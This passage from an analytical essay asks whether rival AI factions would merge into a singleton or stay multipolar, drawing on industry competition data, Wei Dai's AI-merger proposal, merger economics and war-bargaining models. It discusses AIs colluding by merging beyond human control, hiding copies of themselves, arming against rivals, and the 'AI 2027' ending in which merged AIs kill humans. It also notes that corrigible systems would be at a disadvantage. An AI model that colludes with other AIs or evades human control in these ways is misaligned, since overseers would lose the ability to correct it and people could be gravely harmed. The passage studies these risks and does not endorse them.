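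Sutton's model suggests that this comparison is too favourable. When *N* equal firms compete in the model, each spends 1/*N* of its revenue on sunk costs. If a company sank $1 billion of its $13 billion revenue, its market would have room for about thirteen such companies. But one training run is only part of what a developer spends on its models. Goldstein and Salib themselves write that the leading companies put all their profits, and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, into research and development. If competition on quality drives this spending, the spending will rise with revenue, and growth in the market won't make room for many more companies.

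Goldstein and Salib also point to fast followers, companies that match the leaders after a short delay. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, and V3 was far better than GPT-4. Critics objected that the figure left out the cost of the research that made such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published training costs also leave out research, and that anyone can now train a model as good as V3 for about $5 million.

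They expect followers to keep up because better methods halve training costs about every eight months, and because performance rises very slowly with computing power. They say doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If doubling takes a thousand times more, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power gets 79 percent of the leader's performance.

With costs halving every eight months, better methods alone make the leader's system only about 40 percent cheaper to match after six months. A twentyfold cut takes nearly three years. The leader's spending also roughly triples every year, according to estimates that Korinek and Vipra cite. If both trends continue, a company that stays six months behind always needs to spend about a third of what the leader is spending at the time. That is $340 million when the leader spends $1 billion, but about $3.1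 billion two years later.

Some followers have done much better than this. Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one eleventh as much computing power to train as GPT-5, although it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Using more computing power hasn't guaranteed a lead either. By another speculative estimate, xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times as much as GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 147.

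These companies could learn from models on the market and a large body of published research. A leading AI faction might share neither, and its rivals would then have to steal its methods or discover them independently.

Goldstein and Salib also think that user data no longer matters much. Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more human-written text. They now rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems many times and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress therefore depends on how many good problems and virtual practice environments a company's engineers can build. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered people.

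This weakens the comparison with social media, but a lead could still grow in other ways. A developer whose models help it build practice environments and run experiments could benefit from the intelligence feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe. Goldstein and Salib also acknowledge that some skills may require practice in the real world. They imagine a model that learns an electrician's work by watching video and directing a person's actions. If such experience becomes important, a faction that runs more factories and machines will collect more of it, even if it has no customers.

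Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power may be good. Citing work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, they say innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep them improving but can still profit from their discoveries. In AI, roughly four companies compete at the frontier and can charge more for their newest models until followers catch up. Goldstein and Salib think this may be close to ideal, and that even if AI became a natural monopoly, the best policy might be to do nothing for now.

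However, an industry can be highly innovative with only one leader at a time. In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, each innovator has a monopoly until another innovator displaces it. Turnover continues because the current leader can't stop the next innovator from selling a better product. A powerful AI faction might be able to stop its successor, which could make its lead permanent.

Goldstein and Salib also describe a possible world in 2045 in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion but keep only about 1 percent of it as profit. Prices cover little more than the cost of running the models. Thin margins would limit how much wealth each company could accumulate, which would help prevent one from getting far ahead, but they would also leave little money for training. If the products became too similar, the price war that helped customers could drive some of the four out of business.

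### Competition among AI developers

The lead among AI models has changed often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Claude 3 Opus took first place on Epoch AI's index from GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead changed 17 times between then and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest stay since GPT-4's, at just over three months.

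The count covers models rather than companies, so it also rises when a company replaces its own leading model. By Epoch AI's scores, Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, OpenAI took it with GPT-5.2 in December, Google regained it with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and OpenAI regained it with GPT-5.4 Pro in March. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 Pro in the lead. The margins are also small. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro 157.7, while the uncertainty range for each covers about ten points. Some changes of leader may therefore reflect noise in the tests, but such small margins are a sign that the leading companies are close together.

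The economist Brad DeLong similarly writes in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's edge over the others really has shrunk from 26 percent to 6 percent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. A percentage edge on the index is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero, so the lag in months is a better measure. From January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

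Followers can survive for years without ever taking the lead. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Among American companies, newcomers have done better. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and had ample money and computing power, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

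Prices have fallen too. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, a more capable successor released in August 2025. The price drop is weaker evidence of competition than it seems, because a monopolist would also lower its price if its costs fell far enough.

Customer behaviour would be a more direct test. Small suppliers have better prospects if many customers pay for two models and move their work when prices change. Goldstein and Salib think people may go on paying both Anthropic and OpenAI, because some find Claude's personality less frustrating and others prefer ChatGPT for certain tasks. But they cite only one user's online review. OpenAI's lasting lead in users in 2024 suggests that habit may be stronger than they suppose.

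The cost of staying at the frontier is the main reason to doubt that so many companies will remain. Goldstein and Salib cite reports that in February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic raised $30 billion, which few newcomers could match. Companies can also absorb a competitor without formally buying it, as Microsoft did with Inflection. Goldstein and Salib's conclusion covers only the market for models. They agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing, which every developer depends on, look substantially more concentrated.

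Governments may keep some rivals in business. Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that the AI industry could become multipolar because countries fear dependence on American or Chinese technology. Some are willing to accept higher costs or less mature products for independence, and military spending could help their companies grow. If investors lost confidence in expensive frontier models, cheaper open ones could also help smaller countries compete. The institute acknowledges that this forecast is speculative, and the United States and China are still firmly in the lead.

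### Rivals without customers

Most of these protections work through customers. A firm with an unusual product survives because some people prefer it and pay for it. Multi-homing helps a small supplier because customers send it part of their business. In Sutton's model, *S* is the money customers spend, and if *S* is zero, no firm recovers its sunk costs. Investors fund newcomers because they expect future sales.

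An AI faction might have no customers. If it owned mines, power stations and data centres, it could use what it produced for its own purposes. People who preferred a weaker faction of this kind could not keep it going by buying from it.

Factions could be each other's customers. If one were better at making chips and another at supplying energy, both would gain from trade, and each would have a reason to want the other to survive. But unlike an ordinary customer, a rival faction might gain a great deal if its supplier disappeared, because it could take over the supplier's resources and would have one less competitor. It might therefore stop buying once it could make the product itself or seize the plant.

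Because the factions have no customers, they also avoid one of the main ways that firms fail. A company that sells nothing runs out of money, however good its factories are, but a faction can keep running without sales for as long as it holds on to its own energy and computing power.

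## The case that rivals merge by agreement

A faction that can't go bankrupt might still choose to combine with another. In a mailing list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggests that AI systems would find merging much more attractive than companies do. If he is right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, and rivals could disappear without a price war or armed conflict.

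### Trade or merge

Dai starts with two corporations that could both gain by cooperating. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have higher agency costs.

Two AIs have the same options, but they could merge in a way that companies can't. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their aims, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Trade would still have its usual costs, but the merged system would have no permanent agency costs. The two AIs would only have to verify, while building the third, that it would pursue the agreed aims. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

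Suppose trading costs two organizations 3 a year, and merging would cost them 4 a year in agency problems. Two companies would keep trading. But if two AIs could merge for a single payment of 50, they would recover it in about 17 years by no longer paying to trade. Systems that expected to last for centuries might accept a very expensive merger.

Some minds may be able to modify themselves but not merge. Dai suggests that such minds could agree to rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined aims. This would work as well as a merger if they could verify and enforce the agreement, perhaps with the help of a trusted third party. But he notes that the process may stop at two groups, because no third party would remain. The world would then still be multipolar, with an HHI of 5,000 if the two groups were equal. The difficulty might start with three groups, because the third would have its own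 interest in whether the other two combine, so they may not trust it as a referee.

### What a merged system would pursue

Dai describes an AI's aims with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the AI prefers. If A and B have the utility functions *U*₁ and *U*₂, their successor maximizes *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂, where *w* is the weight on A's aims.

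An aim's weight can differ from its share of resources. Suppose the successor has 100 units of resources to divide between the two aims. The middle column of the table assumes diminishing returns, where the value of each aim rises with the square root of the resources it gets, so four times the resources produce only twice the value. The last column assumes that value is proportional to resources.

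| Weight on A's aims | Resources for A's aims, diminishing returns | Resources for A's aims, constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | any amount |
| 0.51 | 52 | 100 |
| 0.63 | 74 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 100 |

With constant returns, the successor spends everything on the aim with the greater weight. B would get nothing even with a weight of 0.49, so it would refuse to merge. The two AIs could instead draw the weights at random. For example, the successor might have a 60 percent chance of pursuing only A's aims and a 40 percent chance of pursuing only B's. Neither should object to the gamble itself, because an AI with constant returns values a 60 percent chance of 100 units as much as 60 units for certain.

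Utility functions also have no common unit. Multiplying *U*₁ by ten leaves A's preferences unchanged but makes them count ten times as much in the sum. The AIs have to agree on a scale before a weight means anything, so it may be simpler to agree on a result and then find weights that produce it.

The two AIs may also disagree about facts. Dai adds in a note that the successor would combine their initial beliefs. But if A is confident that a technology will work and B is confident that it won't, both might prefer a successor that gives more weight to whichever of them turns out to be right, because each would expect to be the one favored.

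### How strength sets the terms

A faction will compare any proposed merger with what it could get by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives an example in which two states bargain over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each state, and both do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than $30.

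Suppose A would win a war against B with probability *p*, and the war would cause A and B losses equal to fractions *a* and *b* of the prize. Both prefer peace if A gets a share of the prize between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Because they lose value by fighting, this range always exists if the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

A stronger faction can demand more. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 of the 100 units A and B have between them. A can expect 64 units from the war and B can expect 16, so both gain from any deal that gives A between 64 and 84. If they split the 20 units saved equally, A gets 74. With diminishing returns, that corresponds to a weight of about 0.63 in the table. The prospect of such a deal gives every faction a reason to arm before it negotiates, which could use up part of what the merger would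 save.

### When mergers between firms fail

Firms can fail to merge even when a merger would benefit them all. Suppose three firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 minus total output. Each firm chooses the output that maximizes its own profit, given what the others produce. Each firm then produces 0.25 and earns 0.0625, at a price of 0.25.

If two of the three firms merge, the two remaining firms each produce 1/3 at a price of 1/3 and earn 0.111. The merged pair used to earn 0.125 between them, so they lose money by merging, while the outsider's profit rises from 0.0625 to 0.111. This happens because the merged firm cuts its output to raise the price, and the outsider responds by selling more. If all three merge, however, they earn 0.25, compared with 0.1875 before.

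Economists call this the merger paradox, and its best-known source is *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983). An earlier version, *Losses from Merger* (1980), shows that a merger in this kind of market loses money unless it includes at least 80 percent of the firms. The required share is higher in large industries.

| Firms at the start | Smallest merger that doesn't lose money |
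|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 17 |
| 100 | 92 |

Salant and colleagues assume that the merged firm produces no more cheaply than its parts did. In the three-firm example, the pair lose only 0.014, so a merger that saved them more than that in fixed costs would be profitable. The result also depends on the merged firm taking its competitors' output as given, and some economists doubt that firms sophisticated enough to merge would still make that assumption afterwards.

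AI factions might save far more than that. If output depends on chips as in Epoch AI's formula, with *c* equal to 1, three equal factions each produce a ninth of what one faction with all the chips would. Two of them would double their joint output by merging, from two ninths to four ninths. Factions without customers also have no price to raise, so a merger would not benefit an outsider as it does the third firm. If the factions can fight, a merger may leave the outsider worse off, which reverses the paradox.

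Even a merger of all the firms in an industry can fail if owners hold out for a better price. Kamien and Zang (1990), in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, model firms that try to buy their competitors. Under simplifying assumptions, they find that one owner can buy a whole industry only if the industry has relatively few firms.

If one firm in the three-firm market tries to buy the other two, each owner knows that staying out will bring a profit of 0.111 if the other sells, so neither will accept less. The buyer would have to pay 0.222 for a monopoly worth 0.25, leaving it with 0.028. That is less than it already earns, so the purchase fails. With ten firms, the other nine owners would demand a total of 1, or four times the monopoly's profit. With only two firms, the buyer pays 0.111 and keeps 0.139, so the purchase succeeds.

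An offer that lapses unless everyone accepts would help, because an owner who refused would go back to earning 0.0625. For this to work, the owners would have to believe the buyer would withdraw. AI factions might make such offers more convincingly than people can, if they could prove in advance how they would respond to a refusal.

### The American merger wave

The historian Naomi Lamoreaux, in *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904*, describes a wave of mergers in which many or all of the competitors in an American manufacturing industry combined at once into a single giant company. In the book's *Introduction* (1985), she counts four such consolidations in 1895, 16 in 1898 and 63 in 1899, but only three in 1904. The economist Pier Paolo Creanza (2025), in *Factories of Ideas?*, puts the number of firms that combined at more than 2,600, with about ten in the average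 consolidation in his data.

Lamoreaux argues that the merger wave was not inevitable. According to her summary, *The Great Merger Movement*, many industries with expensive factories grew very fast after 1887, and then a deep depression began in 1893. The price wars that followed were too severe for ordinary collusion to stop. When share prices recovered at the end of the decade, manufacturers merged across whole industries to end the competition. The law also encouraged mergers. Creanza explains that court rulings from 1895 on made clear that the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law, prohibited cartels but allowed mergers.

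This fits part of Dai's argument, because firms that could not rely on agreements with their competitors merged with them instead. But the law still held the merged companies together, and it might not do the same for factions.

Most of the mergers did not produce lasting dominance. When the consolidated companies tried to raise prices, new firms entered, and Lamoreaux writes that the consolidations' market shares "shrank rapidly". Most consolidations were less efficient than these newcomers and stayed dominant only where they could keep competitors out, as US Steel did for decades by controlling iron ore. The mergers had other benefits. Creanza estimates that consolidation roughly quadrupled the number of new patents among firms that already held patents, mainly because the merged companies set up research laboratories.

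Merged AI factions could lose their lead in the same way only if someone could build a new faction. A merged system that controlled most of the world's advanced chips might prevent that, much as US Steel used its ore against new competitors. If it had also become a singleton, it could forbid any new rival.

### Deals that nobody enforces

Costly war leaves room for a peaceful bargain, but Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states may fail to reach one. The first is private information. If both sides in the $100 example are certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of the $100 gives both that much. They can't always settle their disagreement by talking, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

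Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Japan knew much more about Russia's forces than Russia knew about Japan's. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan.

AI factions might do better by letting a system they build together inspect their secrets and report only the likely outcome of a war. They would have to trust that system not to leak the secrets, and even admitting that a secret weapon exists could make the weapon less effective.

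The other problem is that a faction may be unable to promise not to exploit its future strength. Suppose A and B share an income of 10 a year, and each year's income counts for a tenth less than the year before's, so that the whole future is worth 100. War would cost each of them 10, and the winner would get all the income from then on. B has a 60 percent chance of winning this year but only a 20 percent chance from next year on. War now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10, or 50, to B. If B waits, A will need to offer it a deal worth only 10 next year, since that is all B could then expect from a war. Even if A gives up all of this year's income, waiting is worth only 10 + 0.9 × 10, or 19, to B, so B attacks now.

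Both would have preferred a permanent division of 60 percent for B and 40 percent for A, because war would be worth the equivalent of only 50 percent to B and 30 percent to A. The bargain fails, even though they agree about the odds, because A can't bind itself to accept 40 percent once it could demand more. Powell (2006) similarly finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. Such shifts might be common among AI factions if a faction could suddenly improve its models.

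A merger could solve this problem. If A and B replaced themselves with a successor that gave 60 percent of the income to B's aims, there would be no separate A to grow strong and demand more. Fearon notes that rising states can sometimes avoid attack by transferring some of the sources of their new strength to others. A merger is the extreme case, because both sides would transfer everything to the successor.

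However, the factions have to remain at peace until the transfer is complete. Fearon compares states that would gain a large advantage by striking first to two gunslingers with no sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can be sure that the other won't. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100, whoever attacks first wins all of it 75 percent of the time, and each side loses 20 by fighting. Each side can then expect 55 from attacking first, so each would need at least 55 to keep the peace, and those shares add up to 110.

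Transferring resources in small steps would help, because a faction that broke the agreement would gain only one step's worth. In a footnote on disputes over territory, Fearon explains that war occurs only if even the smallest possible transfer would cause a sudden large change in a state's military chances. Factions could transfer ordinary computing power in very small amounts, but a single system that controlled all of a faction's weapons might be impossible to hand over gradually.

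In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses a less drastic possibility, in which several powers unite by treaty. They would keep their own aims and most of their resources, so the treaty would need continuing supervision, much as trade does in Dai's comparison. The powers could instead build a joint system whose only aim is to enforce the treaty, and give it enough weapons to overrule any of them. That would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though the powers had not merged. The joint system could also be the third party that Dai's last two groups lack, but both groups would first have to verify what they had built.

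### Whether AI systems could merge

Verification is probably the hardest part of Dai's proposal. He imagines AIs with explicit utility functions that a designer could write into a successor. But today's leading models are neural networks, and whatever aims they have lie somewhere in billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet read reliably. Two factions could watch each other train a successor and still not know what it would do once it had all their resources. They would face the same problem people face in aligning AI, and one faction might also hide a flaw in the successor that favoured its aims.

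Dai's proposal avoids one difficulty, because neither faction has to prove what it is. But even a perfect successor would not guarantee that the original systems were gone. A company that sells its factory no longer has it, but an AI might keep a hidden copy of itself, along with some computing power, to use later. Each faction would therefore have to search the other's territory as well as inspect the successor.

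It is also unclear whether current models have aims that anyone could add together. A model usually works for whoever is using it, and it may pursue opposite goals under different instructions. No current AI systems can merge in Dai's sense. Future systems might have clearer aims, and those that could merge might outcompete those that couldn't, which would favour designs that make merging easy. Dai recognizes that an intelligent system may not be a pure maximizer of anything and might, for example, want answers to philosophical questions. He suggests that once it had satisfied such goals, its work on the remaining ones could still fit his description.

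Human control could prevent some mergers. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considers corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change them. Such an AI apparently could not merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that answers to different people, because the merged AI could not preserve both arrangements. Dai sees this as a competitive disadvantage for safe systems, since less controllable AIs could merge without them.

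The people in charge might also have reasons of their own to refuse. Banks that merged in late nineteenth-century New England became much more profitable, but Lamoreaux found that managers who stood to lose blocked many mergers for a long time. Shareholders overcame this resistance only after savings institutions had accumulated large holdings of bank shares. The officials or executives who run a faction might similarly prefer to control an independent faction than to have a share in a richer one they don't control.

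Another objection is that AI systems will probably get better at coordinating gradually. If so, power should become concentrated step by step, and people might notice the danger early enough to intervene. People might also hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, long before AIs can merge perfectly. This gives reason to doubt a sudden merger, but it doesn't rule out a singleton later. Gradual progress could also have sudden effects, because factions might reject every merger while their verification methods were slightly too weak, then accept several soon after the methods became good enough.

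The scenario *AI 2027* imagines such a merger. In one of its two endings, the United States and China negotiate what seems to be a peace agreement with the help of their AI systems. The real compromise is between the AIs, and it produces a new system, Consensus-1, that inherits the distorted values of both. Consensus-1 later kills almost all humans with biological weapons. The scenario is fiction and is not evidence that AIs will merge, but it illustrates how a merger could prevent a war between two factions and still be a disaster for people, because neither faction's aims included human welfare.

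People could do better if some of the factions were aligned. If one of ten equally strong factions is aligned, a fight to the last survivor gives people about a 10 percent chance of getting everything. If all ten have diminishing returns from resources and merge on equal terms, the successor devotes about a tenth of its resources to human interests. Most people would presumably prefer the certain tenth, if the successor's other aims left the Earth habitable.

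## The case that rivals who can fight do not behave like firms

A faction that turns down a merger may have to fight instead. A firm's competitors can lawfully do nothing worse than take its customers, but an armed competitor can take everything else too. Several findings about markets therefore don't apply unchanged to armed rivals.

When a firm goes bankrupt, its competitors have to buy any of its factories or equipment that they want. A faction that defeats another loses only what it spent on the fighting, and it takes the loser's data centres and power stations, which it can use in the next war. The American consolidations of the 1890s lost much of their market share to new firms, but a dominant faction could stop newcomers by force, for example by destroying a new chip factory before it opened.

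Force can also help weak factions if they unite against the leader. And unlike a price war, a real war may destroy much of what the winner hoped to gain. Economists who study conflict have built models for weighing these effects against each other.

### Turning effort into victory

A contest success function converts rivals' fighting efforts into probabilities of winning. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, gives the most common version. If two rivals put efforts of *G*₁ and *G*₂ into fighting, the first wins with probability *G*₁*ᵐ*/(*G*₁*ᵐ* + *G*₂*ᵐ*). With more rivals, the denominator is the sum of *G*ᵐ over all of them. If the rivals settle without fighting, the same formula can represent each one's share of the prize.

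The exponent *m*, called decisiveness here, determines how strongly an advantage in effort affects the result. With efforts of 60 and 40, the stronger side gets 55 percent when *m* is 0.5, 60 percent when it is 1, 69 percent when it is 2 and 88 percent when it is 5.

Decisiveness depends on military technology. Skaperdas suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War had a higher *m* than the feudal levies of medieval Europe, and that such differences affect the size of political units. Nobody has measured *m* for AI factions. It would be high if one software flaw let an attacker disable every copy of a rival's system, and low if even a weak faction could do unbearable damage, because the stronger side would then gain little from extra effort.

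### Arms against output

Resources used for fighting can't be used for production. In Skaperdas's model, two countries each divide their resources between arms and goods. They then either fight over all the goods or share them according to their odds of winning a fight.

Suppose *m* is 1, one side has 150 units of resources and the other has 100, and each unit can make one unit of arms or of goods. Each side does best by putting 62.5 units into arms, so their chances of winning are equal even though one has 60 percent of the resources. Each can expect 62.5 units of goods. The smaller side spends a larger fraction of its resources on arms because most of the goods at stake belong to the other side.

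High productivity can even be a handicap. If one side can make twice as many goods as its rival from the same resources, it gives up twice as many goods for each weapon it makes, so it arms less and wins only 41 percent of the time. Skaperdas mentions the peoples of Central Asia, who repeatedly invaded richer states from Rome to China. In a market, the cheapest producer can drive the others out, but here the others can take what it produces.

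Skaperdas warns against taking this result literally. In more general models, extra resources do bring extra power, for example when the sides dislike risk or produce different goods that are useful together. AI factions might also avoid part of the trade-off between weapons and goods, because research that improves a model could help it design both. The argument from costs is therefore weaker when rivals can fight, but it still applies.

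### Two conditions for lasting anarchy

In conflict economics, anarchy means a system in which participants can seize and defend resources and no authority rules over the participants. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, considers when such a system can last. His examples include international struggles over resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females. He argues that anarchy can be a stable order rather than chaos, with each contestant dividing its effort between using the resources it has and fighting to keep or enlarge them. If AI factions formed a stable anarchy, the world would be multipolar and the factions would be armed.

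Hirshleifer finds that anarchy lasts only if fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns, meaning *m* is low enough, and incomes stay above the minimum contestants need to survive.

Decisiveness matters because the winner of one round has more to spend on the next. Suppose two factions always put the same fraction of their resources into fighting. After each round, they divide all the resources according to the contest success function. The table shows what happens to a faction that starts with 60 percent.

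| Round | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 2 | 53% | 60% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 51% | 60% | 96% | almost 100% |

When *m* is below 1, the stronger faction's lead fades, but when *m* is above 1, the lead grows until the other faction has almost nothing. This growth resembles tipping in a network market, except that it doesn't depend on customers.

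The income condition can fail even when decisiveness is low, because arms use up resources. In the model of arms and goods, two equal factions with 100 units each spend 33 on arms when *m* is 0.5 and 50 when it is 1. Each faction spends more when it has more rivals. With *m* at 0.5, each of four equal factions spends 60 on arms and keeps 40, while each of five keeps 33. If a faction needs 40 to maintain its computers, at most four can survive. An AI system might get by on much less if it could switch off most of its computers and wait, but it would then be an easy target.

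Anarchy can break down without producing a single ruler. Hirshleifer says that it may lead to a hierarchy or to "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves about too much for a territory to be worth defending. Something similar might happen with computing power if no faction could keep intruders out of its machines. No faction could then accumulate enough to dominate, but none would be secure.

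### Free-riding as a brake

Hirshleifer treats each side as a single actor. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) considers groups whose members each have a reason to leave the fighting to others, and gets the opposite result. Rivalry between such groups can be stable even when *m* is well above 1 and each member needs a high income.

Suppose one more unit of fighting effort wins a group of ten members 3 units of resources, which they share equally. The member who makes the effort gives up 1 unit and gets back 0.3, so it does better not to fight. In a larger group, each member's share of any gain is smaller. A group that grows through conquest may therefore find it harder to get its members to fight, which would limit its ability to use one victory to win the next.

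This protection has limits. Hausken finds that the balance gradually becomes easier to upset when fighting is more decisive or costly, when one side fights more efficiently, and when the groups are equal in size. Fewer groups can survive when fighting is more decisive, though more can survive when it is more costly.

A faction of copies that share the same aims might have no free-riding. In the example, a copy would count all 3 units as a gain and would fight. Hausken's reason for expecting stability above *m* = 1 would then no longer hold, and Hirshleifer's model would apply again. Dai expects shared aims to let an organization grow by removing most of its agency costs. If he is right, shared aims would also remove the free-riding that helps protect its rivals.

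The problem would be worse if only some factions had escaped free-riding. An AI faction whose copies all fought as one would have an advantage over a state whose citizens and ministries had their own interests. Even an alliance of perfectly united members would have a similar weakness, because each member would prefer that another attack the leader first.

### Patient rivals may fight to the end

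Firms can sometimes collude to keep prices high. In the standard theory, patience makes this easier, because a firm that cuts its price today loses future profits when its competitors retaliate. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2017) shows that the possibility of bankruptcy can reverse this result. If firms are patient enough and no newcomers can enter, a price war starts almost at once and lasts until at most one firm is left.

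In Wiseman's model, each firm has a level of financial strength that everyone can see. It changes at random over time, depending partly on profits. A run of low profits can bankrupt a firm, and bankrupt firms never return. Any firm can start a price war, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive one.

Suppose two firms sell the same product in a market worth 100 in total, whether they share it or one firm has it all. When a firm is at its strongest and its competitor is at its weakest, it has a 70 percent chance of winning a price war. A very patient firm can therefore expect about 70 by waiting for that moment to attack. If collusion lasted, both firms would eventually get such a moment, so each would need to expect at least 70 from colluding. Collusion therefore can't last, because the firms would need at least 140 between them from a market worth 100.

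The weak firm would offer the strong one most of the future profits to avoid a war. But once the weak firm became strong, it would rather fight than keep paying. The strong firm foresees this, so it attacks while it has the advantage. Wiseman notes that firms could avoid the war if they could commit to future prices. This is a version of the commitment problem that Fearon describes between states, and a merger of AI systems could solve it in the same way.

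More generally, *n* patient firms cannot collude if a firm's best chance of winning, multiplied by the monopoly profit, is greater than 1/*n* of the profit they could earn together. The result also requires that firms can avoid bankruptcy by colluding, that a price war can ruin a competitor, and that every firm's strength keeps moving between high and low levels.

How much rivals can earn together therefore matters. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms sell to customers at opposite ends of a market. Each serves its own half better than the other could, so together they earn twice as much as a monopolist would. Neither gains by ruining the other, however likely it is to succeed, so collusion can last. AI factions with different strengths might be in a similar position if neither could replace the other's work.

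Destruction has the same effect. Suppose two factions share resources worth 100, but a war would destroy 40 of them. A 70 percent chance of winning is then worth only 42, less than the 50 each faction would get from an equal split. The stronger faction would need a winning chance above 83 percent to prefer war. Even resources captured intact may be less useful than they look. Skaperdas points out that a country that conquers territory may be left with too much land for its workers. A faction might similarly capture data centres but lack the energy to run them.

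Wiseman applies his model to wars between countries, with military strength in place of financial strength. Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, extend the argument to any number of countries. They find that war is inevitable if countries are patient enough, and that it spreads quickly. When countries are less patient, peace is easier to keep if they are equally strong or if something preserves the inequalities between them. The number of countries has no consistent effect.

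AI systems that expected to exist for centuries might be the patient rivals these models describe. Powell blames wars on rapid shifts in power, but Wiseman suggests that the prospect of large shifts is enough to cause war, even if they happen gradually. Progress in AI might produce such shifts, since the faction with the best AI model one year could be behind the next.

However, many real industries keep several firms for decades. Wiseman attributes this to impatience and the possibility of entry, and thinks his result is most relevant where firms could soon be forced out, as in new industries that require large investments. *Oligopolistic equilibrium and financial constraints* (Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda, 2020) also models two firms that can drive each other out. One firm is certain to leave eventually, but only for some parameter values.

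Even in Wiseman's model, the outcome is less clear when firms have limited patience. In one example, three firms cannot collude, although two or four could. A price war among three might therefore stop when two are left. In another example, the firms cannot avoid a price war by splitting the profit equally, but they can by giving 90 percent of it to whichever is stronger at the time. Factions might similarly avoid war by tying each one's share to its strength, provided they could observe that strength.

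### Why newcomers can keep rivals alive

In most models, entry destroys collusion because newcomers undercut the existing firms, but Wiseman finds that the possibility of entry can help sustain it. Several incumbents acting together can deter a newcomer that would challenge a single firm. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100 and a newcomer has to pay 10 to enter. Against one incumbent, the newcomer might have a 30 percent chance of winning a price war, so entry would be worth 30 and it would enter. Against four incumbents who all cut their prices together, its chance might be only 5 percent, so entry would be worth 5 and it would stay out.

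A monopolist might face one challenger after another, while a group of firms could deter them, so each firm has a reason to tolerate the others. Wiseman proves that such a group can last if newcomers keep appearing, entry is cheap, the firms are patient enough and the group is large enough. He cites the American steel rail cartel, whose members cut prices in 1897 and drove out firms that had recently entered.

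For AI factions, this argument depends on how hard it is to stop newcomers. If anyone with a stolen model and some rented computers could start a dangerous faction, the existing factions might need each other's help to prevent it. But if new factions needed advanced chips, one faction that controlled the chip factories could keep them out alone, and would not need to spare its rivals for their help. Control over supplies, which protects a monopolist from competitors, would therefore remove one of the few reasons for patient rivals to keep the peace.

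### Attack, lag and defense

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare times rather than shares of power. In their model, the first AI system capable of an attack starts preparing one, and the second starts preparing a defense when it reaches the same stage. A single winner results when attack time is shorter than the lag between the two systems plus defense time.

Suppose an attack takes 10 days to prepare and a defense takes 4. If the second system is 5 days behind, its defense is ready on day 9 and both systems survive. If it is 7 days behind, its defense would be ready on day 11, one day after the attack succeeds. The time each system needs to become capable has no effect, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

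Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each one as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution. The table shows their two numerical cases, giving the average for each quantity and, after the ± sign, its standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies).

| Lag | Attack time | Defense time | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | almost 100% |
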